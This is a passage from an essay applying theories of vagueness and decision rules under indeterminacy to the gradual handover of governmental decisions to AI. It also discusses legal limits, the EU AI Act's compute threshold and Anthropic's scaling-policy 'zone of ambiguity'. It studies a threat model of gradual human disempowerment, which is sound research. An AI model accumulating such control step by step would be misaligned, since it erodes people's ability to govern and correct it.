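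People can also show the opposite pattern, enhanced contrast, in which they abandon their starting category early, perhaps because each new case looks so unlike the first. In the table's hypothetical example, a panel with no memory of earlier steps would switch at about step 550.

| Pattern | Handing decisions over: switches to "yes" at about | Taking decisions back: switches to "no" at about |
|---|---|---|
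| Order makes no difference | 550 | 550 |
| Hysteresis | 600 | 500 |
| Enhanced contrast | 500 | 600 |

If people's judgments show hysteresis, they will raise the alarm late and then want many decisions back before they are satisfied. If their judgments show enhanced contrast, they will raise the alarm early and declare themselves recovered early.

### What the experiments found

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raffman and two psychologists published an experiment in 2014 that confirmed the predicted hysteresis, meaning that people stayed longer with the category they had started from. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley had looked for the same effect in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013) and mainly found the reverse. Their participants classified squares on the border between green and blue, or between yellow and orange, as the colours changed in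 order. In two different tasks, people showed enhanced contrast, switching categories sooner.

The two results may be compatible. Raffman's prediction is about people who turn back after switching categories, while Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley tested how long an initial category lasts. Raffman's data also contained some enhanced contrast. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, found that people classifying one colour of a pair contrasted it with the other. The same happened with pictures of more familiar kinds of things, so the effect was not only a product of colour vision.

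Experiments with coloured squares are weak evidence about how people judge institutions. Participants see the whole range of colours in one sitting and have nothing at stake, and looking at a green square doesn't change what they want, whereas a handover could take decades, and the people who judge its end may not be the people who judged its beginning. The experiments make it plausible that a verdict can depend on what came before it, but they give little reason to expect hysteresis rather than contrast in judgments about parliaments.

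*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* uses such order effects to argue that colours, if they are what ordinary colour words name, cannot be physical or otherwise objective. The same conclusion does not follow for power. The order in which people consider cases may affect whether they call a minister powerless, but it does not affect whether the minister can overrule a piece of software.

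In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) asked 52 Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and another 56 for the greatest height that makes it false. The average answers were about 15 centimetres apart. They found similar gaps when they asked about limits that are exact but unfamiliar, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians. The four researchers, who included Williamson, concluded that people treat vague words as having sharp boundaries they do not know. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, think the same data partly support theories that treat borderline sentences as neither true nor false.

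Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, logic and use*, noticed a flaw in the questions. The questionnaire asked for the smallest height, but then had students fill in a height at or above which a man can truly be called tall. Any large enough number is a correct answer, so cautious students could give a higher one to be safe. They gave the original questions to 283 Canadian undergraduates and clearer ones to another 158. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average lower limit for "true" and the second is the average upper limit for "false".

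| Word | Italians, original questions | Canadians, original questions | Canadians, clearer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall (cm) | 179.6 and 164.1 | 182.5 and 177.3 | 166.9 and 173.5 |
| Old (years) | 76.6 and 62.3 | 58.6 and 52.3 | 38.7 and 43.7 |
| Long, of a film (minutes) | 165.2 and 122.0 | 144.5 and 124.1 | 99.4 and 106.6 |

The gaps disappeared with the clearer questions, and the two ranges for "tall" overlapped. Serchuk and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind cannot reliably support any theory of vagueness. Their questions still presupposed a sharp limit, and some students left them blank or wrote that they were absurd.

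The results are more useful for showing how much standards vary. Asked the same question, Italian students on average put the start of old age at about 77 and Canadian students at about 59, although Serchuk and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, who counts as old also depends on whether the judge is 16 or 50. "Old" resembles "disempowered" more closely than "green" does, because everyone who judges old age is getting older. But a difference between teenagers and people of 50 does not prove that any one person's standard changed, since the two generations may always have differed.

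### Whether people would notice

Suppose people at step 100 say that the people of a country whose courts run on software have lost their influence. By step 600 the courts do run on software, and people say they have plenty of influence. They know more about what such courts are like, and they may have changed their minds for good reasons. But if they are only using a lower standard, they have not corrected the earlier verdict, just as the casting agent did not correct herself on the second day. People at step 100 can truthfully say, by their own standard, that people at step 600 will be disempowered. They can also know that people at step 600 will truthfully deny it by their own lower standard. Contextualists do not rank the two standards, so anyone deciding what to do at step 100 still has to choose which one to care about.

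How late people notice a loss also depends on how far back they look. Suppose again that every handover removes a thousandth of the influence people had at step 0, and that they raise the alarm once their influence is less than half what it was at some earlier step.

| What people compare the present with | Step at which they raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | 501 |
| 300 steps earlier | 701 |
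| 200 steps earlier | 801 |
| 100 steps earlier | 901 |

If each handover instead removed a thousandth of the remaining influence, people who looked back 200 steps would always find that they had lost about 18%, and they would never raise the alarm.

An official index can have the same weakness. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, with a review required whenever any part of it falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. If that amount were five points, a part that fell by four points every year would never trigger a review. Sahoo also proposes warning thresholds, which could catch a slow decline if nobody lowered them.

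"We would notice" is therefore a prediction about memory, attention and standards. *Vague judgment* (Égré 2017) suggests a way to test it, by separating how accurately people represent a quantity, such as someone's height, from the criterion they use to decide whether that person is "tall". Researchers could ask the public every few years how much influence people have and whether it is enough to count as meaningful, then compare the answers with a list of who can overrule whom. If people overestimated their influence, better information might correct them. If they described their shrinking influence accurately and still called it meaningful, their criterion would have changed, and more information about who controls what would not reverse that change.

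## Choosing the next step under each theory

Suppose that at step 550 a government must decide whether to allow the next 50 handovers, which would bring a known benefit. Officials have a complete list of who controls what, so they know which step they have reached. The theories of vagueness matter most to their decision if all the harm comes at once. So assume for now that people suffer a fixed loss, H, when they become disempowered, and that the handovers do no other harm.

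In the examples, H is 600 units. We use the same 300 possible cut-offs, from step 401 to step 700, for all three theories.

### The same number for different reasons

An epistemicist can treat all 300 possible cut-offs as equally likely. The next 50 handovers do harm only if the real cut-off lies between steps 551 and 600. If it came earlier, people have already suffered the loss, and if it comes later, these handovers won't reach it. The chance that it lies in that range is 50/300, or 1/6, so the expected loss is H/6, which is 100 units.

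A degree theorist can reach the same figure without mentioning chance. Williams illustrates the method in *Indeterminate Oughts* with a bower bird that wants as many blue objects as possible and can make either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the two count as 1.2 blue objects, so the bird should make them. If each is blue to degree 0.4, they count as only 0.8, so it should make the clear one. Similarly, "people are disempowered" is 1/2 true at step 550 and 2/3 true at step 600. If people suffer H in proportion to how true that sentence is, the 50 handovers add a sixth of H, again 100 units.

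If the benefit is 120 units, both theorists calculate an expected gain of 20 units for the government. But on the epistemicist's account it has a 5/6 chance of gaining 120 and a 1/6 chance of losing 480, whereas on the degree theorist's account it gains 20 for certain. A risk-averse government could reasonably refuse the gamble and accept the certain gain.

Smith's rule for confidence hides this difference. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016) quotes the rule as "degree of belief is expected truth-value". Officials who know that the world will be at step 600, where the sentence is 2/3 true, should then be 2/3 confident that people will be disempowered. They should be equally confident if they think the sentence has a 2/3 chance of being completely true and a 1/3 chance of being completely false. Multiplying their confidence by H gives 400 units in both cases, but they are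 gambling only in the second. Officials who care about risk therefore need to know whether their confidence comes from partial truth or from uncertainty, as well as how high it is.

The degree theorist can calculate the loss from the 50 handovers between steps 550 and 600 by subtracting the loss at step 550 from the loss at step 600. Another method is to multiply H by the degree to which "people are safe at step 550 and disempowered at step 600" is true, but the result depends on the rule for "and". By Łukasiewicz's rules the sentence is half true, which gives a loss of 300 units. Applying the same calculation to all six blocks of 50 between steps 400 and 700 gives a total loss of 1,200 units, although people have only 600 to lose. Edgington's rule gives the sentence a value of 1/6 and avoids this double counting.

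Williams suggests that degree theorists could instead choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. This rule is dangerous when one outcome is much worse than the others. Suppose the benefit is only 60 units. On Edgington's figures, it is 5/6 true that the next 50 handovers cause no loss, and so 5/6 true that the government does best to allow them. A government following the rule would go ahead even though the weighted loss is 100, and would do the same if H were six million. A degree theorist does better to weigh the losses themselves.

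Before epistemicists can rely on H/6, they need to settle whether not knowing the cut-off is uncertainty about facts or about value. Williams thinks that uncertainty about facts should affect what people ought to do, but that uncertainty about value should not. The next 50 handovers lose either 600 units or nothing, and the officials cannot tell which. If not knowing the cut-off is uncertainty about value, they may not average over these two possibilities. Williams is inclined to treat this ignorance as factual if epistemicism is true, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

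### When it is unsettled whether the loss occurs

According to supervaluationism, the next 50 handovers make people lose 600 units on the 50 sharpenings that put the cut-off between steps 551 and 600. They cause no loss on the other 250, where the cut-off comes earlier or later. If the benefit is less than 600 units, "allowing these handovers leaves people worse off" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

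This depends on how we describe the loss. We could say that people suffer it when they are disempowered, or when *it is true* that they are disempowered. These descriptions are equivalent in classical logic, but Williams points out that they differ if sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. "People are disempowered" would then become true only when it is true on every sharpening, so the entire loss would occur at step 700 and none at any earlier handover. A supervaluationist who thinks it is unsettled when the loss occurs should leave out "it is true that".

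In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) asks how to choose in such cases, starting with a simpler one. Alpha cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars later if Alpha pays a hundred dollars now. This is an excellent investment if Alpha is Omega, but otherwise he would do better to spend the money on a party before he goes in.

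One answer is a rule called Caprice, which Williams takes from Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. In its simplest form, it permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. The government may also allow or refuse the handovers, since allowing them is best on 250 sharpenings and refusing them is best on 50.

Caprice gives this answer whether the benefit is 1 unit or 599. An epistemicist who maximises expected value would refuse any benefit below 100 units and accept any above it. At exactly 100 the options are tied, and one more unit would settle the choice. Some philosophers think hard choices don't work this way. Williams applies Ruth Chang's account of such choices to someone torn between donating to an arts charity and a homeless charity, a case he takes from Schoenfield. Adding a penny to one donation does not make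 the choice easier. Caprice fits that experience, but it ignores amounts that seem to matter. Most people would want a government to demand more than 1 unit of benefit for a decision that loses 600 units on 50 of 300 sharpenings.

Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which people choose at random, and the chance of choosing each option equals the share of sharpenings on which it is better. The government would go ahead with a chance of 5/6, however large the benefit. The epistemicist gives the same figure as the chance that no harm will follow. Williams distinguishes choosing at random from holding a lottery. A government that holds a lottery gets a mixture of the two results, which on every sharpening is worse than taking the better option. So Caprice permits either choice but forbids the lottery.

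Weirich defends a similarly permissive rule for people who lack exact probabilities or values, as long as the description of each outcome includes the risk they took. On every sharpening, a government that regards gambling with people's self-government as bad in itself could subtract something from the value of going ahead. If it subtracted more than the benefit, refusing would be best on all of them. Weirich was not writing about borderline cases, though, so anyone applying the rule to them would have to explain how an unsettled loss can be a risk.

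### Permissible, impermissible or neither

Caprice permits an act that is permissible on some ways of making the agent's beliefs exact but not on others. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, thinks it is indeterminate whether such an act is permissible. On this view, an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every way of making the beliefs exact, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If we apply the view to sharpenings of "disempowered", it is indeterminate whether the government may allow the next 50 handovers.

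That answer is faithful to supervaluationism but doesn't help officials decide. Rinard replies that a theory of choice need not classify every act as permissible or impermissible. Williams answers that officials who did not know what to do because the matter was indeterminate would learn only that what they ought to do is indeterminate, which leaves them where they started. They have to do something, and refusing to decide has the same effect as refusing the handovers.

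Williams argues that no neutral critic could object to acting on one sharpening. Anyone who condemns the government for going ahead has to assume that the cut-off lies in the next 50 steps, and that assumption is no better supported than the government's assumption that it doesn't.

But *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) shows that a neutral critic can sometimes object. Suppose the benefit is 60 units and the government can set up a human-staffed backup authority before allowing the handovers. If people become disempowered during these 50 steps, the backup reduces the loss from 600 units to 150. Otherwise it makes no difference. The table gives the results for a free backup and for one that costs 10 units.

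| Option | Cut-off outside the 50 steps (250 sharpenings) | Cut-off within them (50 sharpenings) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow, no backup | +60 | −540 | −40 |
| Allow, free backup | +60 | −90 | +35 |
| Allow, backup costing 10 | +50 | −100 | +25 |

Going ahead without a free backup makes no sense, because having the backup is better on 50 sharpenings and no worse on the rest. But Caprice permits going ahead without it, because that option is tied for best on the 250 sharpenings where the backup makes no difference. On Rinard's view, it is indeterminate whether going ahead without the backup is permissible. Both answers seem wrong, and a critic can say so without favouring any sharpening. Bales therefore proposes that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

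Now suppose the only backup available costs 10 units. Going ahead with this backup is second best on every sharpening. If the cut-off lies within the 50 steps, refusing is better, and if it lies outside them, going ahead without the backup is better because it saves 10 units. Caprice therefore forbids paying for the backup but permits going ahead with no protection. Williams accepts such consequences. For example, if it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, doctors may give the best treatment or none, but not a cheap and mediocre treatment as a compromise.

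Bales offers two principles, Modest and Cardinal Hedging, and leaves readers to choose between them. Modest forbids options that are best on no sharpening, so it rules out the paid backup, but it also rules out going ahead without a backup when one is free. Cardinal Hedging picks the option with the highest total value across all sharpenings. With equal weights, this is also the option with the highest average value, so if the backup costs 10 units, the government should pay for it and go ahead.

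A simpler kind of hedging would permit any option that no other option beats or equals on every sharpening. Bales rejects this rule using the example of Bertha, who is about to enter the Cabinet. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 paid to whoever comes out, or have $50.01 paid at both times. Compared with taking $100 now, splitting the money is two cents better on the sharpening where she survives and $49.99 worse on the one where she doesn't. The rule permits her to split the money, so it ignores how much she stands to gain or lose, which is also the problem with Caprice.

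Cardinal Hedging seems the best of these rules for a government, because it is hard to defend a rule that forbids a small sacrifice to protect against a large loss. It also gives the supervaluationist the same arithmetic as the epistemicist. With equal weights, the next 50 handovers count as a loss of H/6. But a supervaluationist cannot explain the weights as chances of being right, as an epistemicist can. Bales defends equal weights as a way of staying neutral and allows unequal ones if some sharpenings seem to deserve more attention. Neither suggestion fully explains why the value of an act should depend on how many sharpenings of each kind there are.

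### Six acceptable blocks and one bad result

Suppose a government starts at step 400 and considers handovers in blocks of 50, so that it faces six decisions before step 700. Each block brings 60 units of benefit. On any one sharpening, one block does 600 units of harm and the other five do none. Caprice permits each block when the government considers it on its own, because each is harmless on some sharpenings. But a government that allows all six gets 360 units of benefit and 600 of harm, which leaves it 240 units worse off on every sharpening.

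A government could hand over everything by changing sharpenings only once. At step 400, officials could put the cut-off at step 680 and allow the first five blocks because the loss was still far off. At step 650, they could put it at step 420 instead, so the loss would have happened long ago and they would have no reason to forgo the last 60 units. They would have said first that it was too early to worry and then that it was too late, and each claim is acceptable on some sharpening.

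Averaging prevents this. An epistemicist who maximises expected value allows a block only if it brings more than 100 units, so six such blocks together bring more than the 600 units lost. The degree theorist's weighted losses and Cardinal Hedging give the same protection. But a risk-averse epistemicist can make the opposite mistake. If every block brings 120 units, the six together gain 720 and lose exactly 600 wherever the cut-off is, so only the timing of the loss is uncertain. A government that refused each block as too risky would give up a guaranteed net gain of 120 units.

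Williams describes the same problem for Alpha. After Alpha has invested, the broker offers him half his money back if he cancels the payment to Omega. On the sharpening where Alpha is not Omega, he gains by cancelling and loses nothing, so Caprice permits him to accept. But if he does both, he has paid the broker $50 for nothing, whether or not he is Omega. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a related argument about successive choices to conclude that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities.

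Rinard can describe the six blocks without contradiction. "Every block is permissible" is false on every sharpening, although no particular block is determinately impermissible. The sorites premise had the same status on the supervaluationist's account. A government that allows all six has therefore definitely made a mistake, but nothing settles which block it was wrong to allow. This is a good diagnosis, but it comes too late to help anyone deciding about the fourth block. The wider debate about imprecise probabilities is also unresolved. Karge (2021) reports Seamus Bradley's finding that some of the theories that answer Elga have a different defect, because they undermine a central reason for using imprecise probabilities at all. Karge modifies the supervaluationist theory to meet both objections.

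### Holding a government to its earlier choices

According to Williams, Weatherson's own version of Caprice avoids the problem because it applies to whole sequences of acts. A sequence is permissible only if the whole sequence is best on at least one sharpening. The government may then stop at step 400, 450, 500, 550, 600 or 650, since each is best on 50 sharpenings, but it may not continue to step 700.

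Real governments cannot plan every future decision, so Williams turns this into a rule they can apply one decision at a time. After each act, they discard the sharpenings on which that act was not permissible and use only the rest from then on. Allowing the first block removes the cut-offs from 401 to 450, allowing the next removes those from 451 to 500, and so on. The table combines this rule with Randomize.

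| Step reached | Sharpenings left | Chance of allowing the next block | Overall chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 450 | 250 | 4/5 | 1/6 |
| 500 | 200 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 550 | 150 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 600 | 100 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 650 | 50 | 0 | 1/6 |

At step 650, refusing the next block is best on all the remaining sharpenings, so the government has to stop. The rule reliably prevents the worst result but does little to slow the government before the end, especially if it decides on one handover at a time. In that case, 30 sharpenings would remain at step 670, and the government would still allow the next handover with a probability of 29/30. Williams sees this as a strength when the same model describes people judging a series of colours, because it explains why they feel such pressure to repeat their last verdict, but that pressure is less desirable in a government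 that is giving away its powers.

The protection also depends on when the government starts keeping track. If it starts at step 550 with all 300 sharpenings, 150 of them put the cut-off in the past. On those, none of the three remaining blocks crosses the cut-off, so the government may go straight on to step 700. To prevent that, the government would have to treat the handovers between steps 400 and 550 as its own choices, which committed it to a later cut-off. But different ministries and firms may have made those handovers over many years, perhaps without asking whether people were becoming disempowered, so it is not obvious that their decisions commit anyone to a view about the word "disempowered".

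Elga found a further problem, which Williams also discusses. Suppose officials can earn 1 unit by putting off their decision for a month, and will still have the same options afterwards. They should obviously wait. But if they know that they will then choose at random, waiting is worse than the best immediate choice on every sharpening. Refusing now is worth nothing wherever the cut-off lies. If the cut-off lies outside the next 50 steps, going ahead now is worth 60 units, while waiting is worth only 51 because they might refuse later. If it lies within those steps, waiting is worth −449 because they would probably go ahead.

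Williams suggests several solutions. The most ambitious assumes that officials will be rational when the month is over, and that what is rational varies with what is best from one sharpening to another. On each sharpening, officials can then count on later doing what is best on that sharpening, so waiting is worth 61 units where going ahead is best and 1 unit where refusing is best. This makes waiting the best option on every sharpening, as it should be.

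To stay consistent with their earlier choices, officials must treat each new choice as deciding what they believe about the cut-off. A government that allows the next 50 handovers then comes to believe that the cut-off is not among them, and acts on that belief from then on. Williams admits that such a judgement is groundless and that people should feel uneasy about making it, because the same process could just as easily have produced the opposite judgement. A good agent avoids having to make such judgements by choosing a determinately permissible option when there is one.

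This last point could matter more to the government than the rules for choosing at random. So far, refusing has counted as impermissible on 250 sharpenings, because it gives up 60 units for nothing. Many people think a government may forgo a benefit as long as it doesn't bring ruin on its citizens. If they are right, refusing is permissible on every sharpening, while going ahead is permissible on only 250. Williams's view then favours refusing, because only refusing is sure to be permissible. But it would also favour refusing a benefit of 599 units, which most people would find too cautious.

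The philosopher Sarah Moss has argued against making earlier choices binding. She compares people with imprecise beliefs to people in a moral dilemma, who must identify with one of several competing views to act. They may later sincerely identify with another view and act on that instead. On her account this need not be irrational, even if the two acts together leave them worse off than necessary. It would be odd if a choice made without grounds bound everything a person did afterwards.

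Moss's argument is plausible for one person with one dilemma, but it is harder to accept for the six blocks, where a single change of mind results in a loss of 240 units and officials have an obvious motive to change their minds. The officials at step 650 might sincerely think that people lost their influence at step 420, and they might not be the officials who allowed the earlier blocks. Under Williams's rule, they must honour a judgement that had no basis when their predecessors made it. The best reason for doing so is that people will otherwise suffer a loss that nobody at step 400 would have accepted in exchange for the benefits.

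### When the loss follows the amount of control

All these difficulties come from assuming that the loss occurs at once, when people become disempowered. Suppose instead that the loss depends on how much control people have given up, as the argument from small differences suggests, and that each handover adds 1 unit to it. The next 50 handovers then add 50 units. An epistemicist gets this total wherever the cut-off is, a supervaluationist gets it on every sharpening, and a degree theorist can calculate it without knowing how true "people are disempowered" is.

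If the benefit is 60 units, the government gains 10 for certain by going ahead. Going ahead is best on every sharpening, so Caprice, Rinard's theory and both of Bales's principles endorse it. If the benefit is 40 units, they all reject it. The government also doesn't have to rule out sharpenings or remember earlier choices, because six blocks with a gain of 10 units each produce 60 in total.

The theories can still disagree if part of the loss is fixed. Suppose people lose 1 unit with each handover and a further 30 when they stop governing themselves. The epistemicist's expected loss over the next 50 handovers is 50 + 30/6, or 55 units, and the degree theorist's weighted loss is the same. The supervaluationist gets a loss of 50 units on 250 sharpenings and 80 on the other 50.

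| Benefit of the next 50 handovers | Epistemicism and degree theory | Supervaluationism |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 52 | Refuse | Unsettled |
| 60 | Allow | Unsettled |
| 90 | Allow | Allow |

The choice of theory can change the decision only if the benefit is between 50 and 80 units, a range of 30 units, which equals the fixed part of the loss. The fixed part also limits the damage from changing sharpenings. Six blocks that each bring 52 units of benefit produce 312 units of benefit and 330 of loss, so a government that allowed them all under the simple version of Caprice would have a net loss of 18 units. Its net loss could never exceed 30 units if the benefit were large enough for Caprice to permit each block.

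## What each theory means for setting limits

A government could set a legal limit on handovers in advance and stop when it reaches that limit, rather than weigh each block of handovers separately. For an epistemicist, the limit leaves a safety margin before a cut-off that no study will find. For a supervaluationist, the legislature creates the line by setting the limit. A degree theorist can do without a single line and let legal duties grow as "people are disempowered" becomes truer.

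### A margin short of a hidden cut-off

Epistemicists have to decide how large a risk to accept. Suppose a legislature will tolerate a 5% chance that people are already disempowered when the handovers stop. If every step from 401 to 700 is equally likely to be the cut-off, the limit is step 415. If steps near the middle are more likely, the limit is about step 447. Neither figure is an estimate of where the cut-off lies.

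Leaving a margin means giving up benefits. If the cut-off is step 523, a country that stops at step 415 forgoes 107 handovers that would have been safe, and nobody will be able to show that it did. Firms could quantify their losses, while defenders of the limit could point only to a risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of problem with any limit on AI's influence. They argue that the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and that countries that accept limits may fall behind countries that don't. They think such limits will mostly be stopgaps.

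Expected value alone does not always justify a margin. Under the assumptions of the H/6 example, every borderline handover carries the same expected loss. If every handover also brings the same benefit, the government should allow either all of them or none. To stop partway, it needs another reason, such as benefits that shrink as the handovers go on or a cap on the total risk.

Environmental scientists already set limits with a margin. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" for nine processes, including climate change and the use of fresh water. They estimate a zone of uncertainty for a process and put the boundary at its safe end. In the 2015 revision by Will Steffen and colleagues, the zone for carbon dioxide runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, and the boundary is 350. The revision lowered the upper end of the zone from 550 without having to move the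 boundary. But the atmosphere had passed 350 in the late 1980s, about twenty years before anyone proposed the boundary. A society that adopted a similar limit on handing decisions to AI might find that it had already passed it, and would then have to choose whether to take decisions back.

Better climate science can narrow the zone for carbon dioxide, but research can't narrow the borderline region of "disempowered" in the same way. Some of the other boundaries are more like handover. Critics at the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre, objected in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. Rockström and colleagues had allowed for this by setting the boundary, where they knew of no threshold, at a distance from a level they judged to be dangerous. A legislature could do the same for handover without believing in a hidden cut-off, as long as it admitted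 that the level was a judgement.

### A line that somebody draws

If supervaluationists are right, there is no cut-off to keep a distance from. A law that defined people as disempowered from step 550 would make the word "disempowered" precise for legal purposes. Any line inside the borderline region fits the word's existing meaning, so experts could not discover the right one. Setting a limit therefore requires deciding who has the authority to choose the line.

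The lines are equally acceptable as definitions of disempowerment, but stopping at step 450 could have very different consequences from stopping at step 650, and a legislature should choose between them by comparing harms and benefits. It could also stop at step 300 as a precaution, but it could not claim that people become disempowered there.

People can always ask to move a stipulated line by one more step. Suppose the limit is step 550 and a ministry wants to hand over one more kind of decision to AI. The limit is clear, but the ministry can truthfully say that step 551 would have been just as acceptable. A year later, another ministry can say the same about step 552. If legislators grant every such request, each new limit will be as defensible as the one before, and after 150 amendments the limit will be step 700.

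The best reply is that a limit is useful only if it stays where it is. The ministry has not shown that step 550 was a mistake, since no line was correct before the legislature chose one. But once people have relied on step 550, there is a new reason to keep it. This partly answers the complaint that Williams's rule binds officials to groundless judgements. A constitution could strengthen the reply by requiring a large majority to move the limit and requiring legislators to compare each proposal with the original limit instead of the latest one, so that the limit does not shift as standards do.

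The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets an exact threshold but allows exceptions to it. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Because that phrase is vague, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

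Nobody thinks that a single extra operation makes a model dangerous. The threshold only determines who has to produce an argument, so the legislators did not need to find the point at which capabilities become high-impact. A similar law on handover could presume that people are losing meaningful influence once AI systems make more than, say, 30% of major decisions in some part of government. Ministries could exceed that share only if they showed that officials could still reverse the systems' decisions. An epistemicist could accept this law as easily as a supervaluationist, provided the percentage was low enough.

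Such a presumption depends on a measure that people can check and that stays connected to what they care about. The EU's number is likely to lose that connection as better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computation, which is why the Commission has the power to change it. Checking is harder between rival states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the example of a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable instrument for AI systems, although they think limits on computing power might work for military ones. People's remaining influence would be harder to inspect than missiles or computing power.

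### Duties that rise by degrees

Degree theorists can attach different duties to different degrees of truth. The table shows one possible scheme, again assuming that "people are disempowered" becomes truer at a constant rate between steps 400 and 700.

| Degree of truth | Step | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 401 | Publish a list of what AI systems decide |
| 0.25 | 475 | Keep trained staff who could take over |
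| 0.5 | 550 | Obtain the legislature's approval for each handover |
| 0.75 | 625 | Start taking decisions back |

Real proposals have a similar structure. Anthropic (2026) set a goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder" to governments, with policies that become stricter as the risk increases. The scheme in the table still has four exact triggers, and a ministry could dispute each one as it would a single limit. But misplacing a single trigger matters less. A country that puts the second trigger thirty steps too late will train its backup staff late, which is a smaller mistake than stopping all handovers thirty steps too late.

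A charge that rose with every handover would avoid triggers within the borderline region. Suppose each handover brings a ministry 2 units of benefit, and the charge per handover rises evenly from nothing at step 400 to 4 units at step 700. The charge reaches 2 units at step 550, so ministries stop there without a law that names that step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar, a progressive tax on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation in important parts of the economy. The weakness is that the stopping point depends on the benefits. If better AI systems raised the benefit of each handover to 5 units, ministries would pay the charge and continue past step 700.

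Some duties, such as holding a referendum or declaring an emergency, cannot be carried out by degrees the way spending on backup staff can. If the truth of "people are disempowered" rises by 1/300 at each step, no step gives officials a better reason to call the referendum than the step before it, so they can always wait for one more. Graded duties are therefore useful for slowing a handover and preparing to reverse it, but a country that wants to be sure of stopping it also needs a fixed limit.

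### Leaving the limit vague

A legislature could also avoid numbers and forbid any handover that "deprives people of meaningful influence". Courts would then decide what the phrase covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates or a toy car. Hart called such unclear cases the penumbra of the rule. He thought judges could not settle them by deduction and had to consider what the law ought to be.

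Timothy Endicott, who wrote *Vagueness in Law* (2000), has argued that a vague rule can be less arbitrary than an exact one. A law against child neglect would work badly if it listed how many minutes parents may leave a child of each age alone, because so much depends on the child and the place. The same is true of handovers. If the law allowed at most 550 kinds of decision to be handed over, a ministry could stay within the limit by merging two kinds into one. A rule based on "meaningful influence" would be harder to evade by recounting.

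Sorensen replied in 2001 that vagueness has no function in law. He thinks people who praise it are usually praising generality, or cases that a judge can resolve by finding out more. In a true borderline case, a judge has nothing more to find out, so a court is no better able to decide it than whoever passed it on. The judge has to give a verdict anyway, and Sorensen thinks a judge who presents it as what the law already required is being insincere.

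Asgeirsson accepts part of this. He thinks that some of the benefits Endicott describes come from words that combine many considerations, as "neglect" does, and not from borderline cases. But he thinks delegation can make sense even when the court is no better able to discover the answer. A legislature may save time by leaving rare cases to others, or may want them decided by someone who can see the particular circumstances. This seems right, especially if supervaluationists are correct, because the judge then has no hidden answer to discover and can honestly say that the court is completing the law.

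Courts would still be badly placed to limit a gradual handover. Endicott imagines a million people on trial for holding raves, under a law against music loud enough to cause serious distress. Each played the music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The court should convict the first defendant and acquit the last, but it has no good reason to switch at any particular defendant. Judges would face the same problem with handovers, because they are supposed to treat like cases alike. A court that allowed step 549 would find it hard to forbid step 550. Respect for precedent could therefore lead courts to act as if the main premise of the sorites argument were true, and to allow every step in the borderline region, one judgment at a time.

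### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic has tried to apply limits of this kind to its own models. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, originally tied stricter safeguards to capability levels specified in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It hoped the levels would help other companies and governments agree on when to act.

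In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened, because preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity". It had introduced the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with only a weak argument that others should do the same.

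Much of the difficulty in setting limits came from poor measurement. Anthropic gave the example of biological weapons. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A faster and more realistic test would have reduced this uncertainty, whichever theory of vagueness is true.

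No test can settle every disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for known types of weapon covers systems that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds". If a perfect trial showed that such people succeed 5 times in 100 without the model and 9 times in 100 with it, two experts could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the help was significant. A larger trial would not end their disagreement, because they would be disagreeing about a borderline case.

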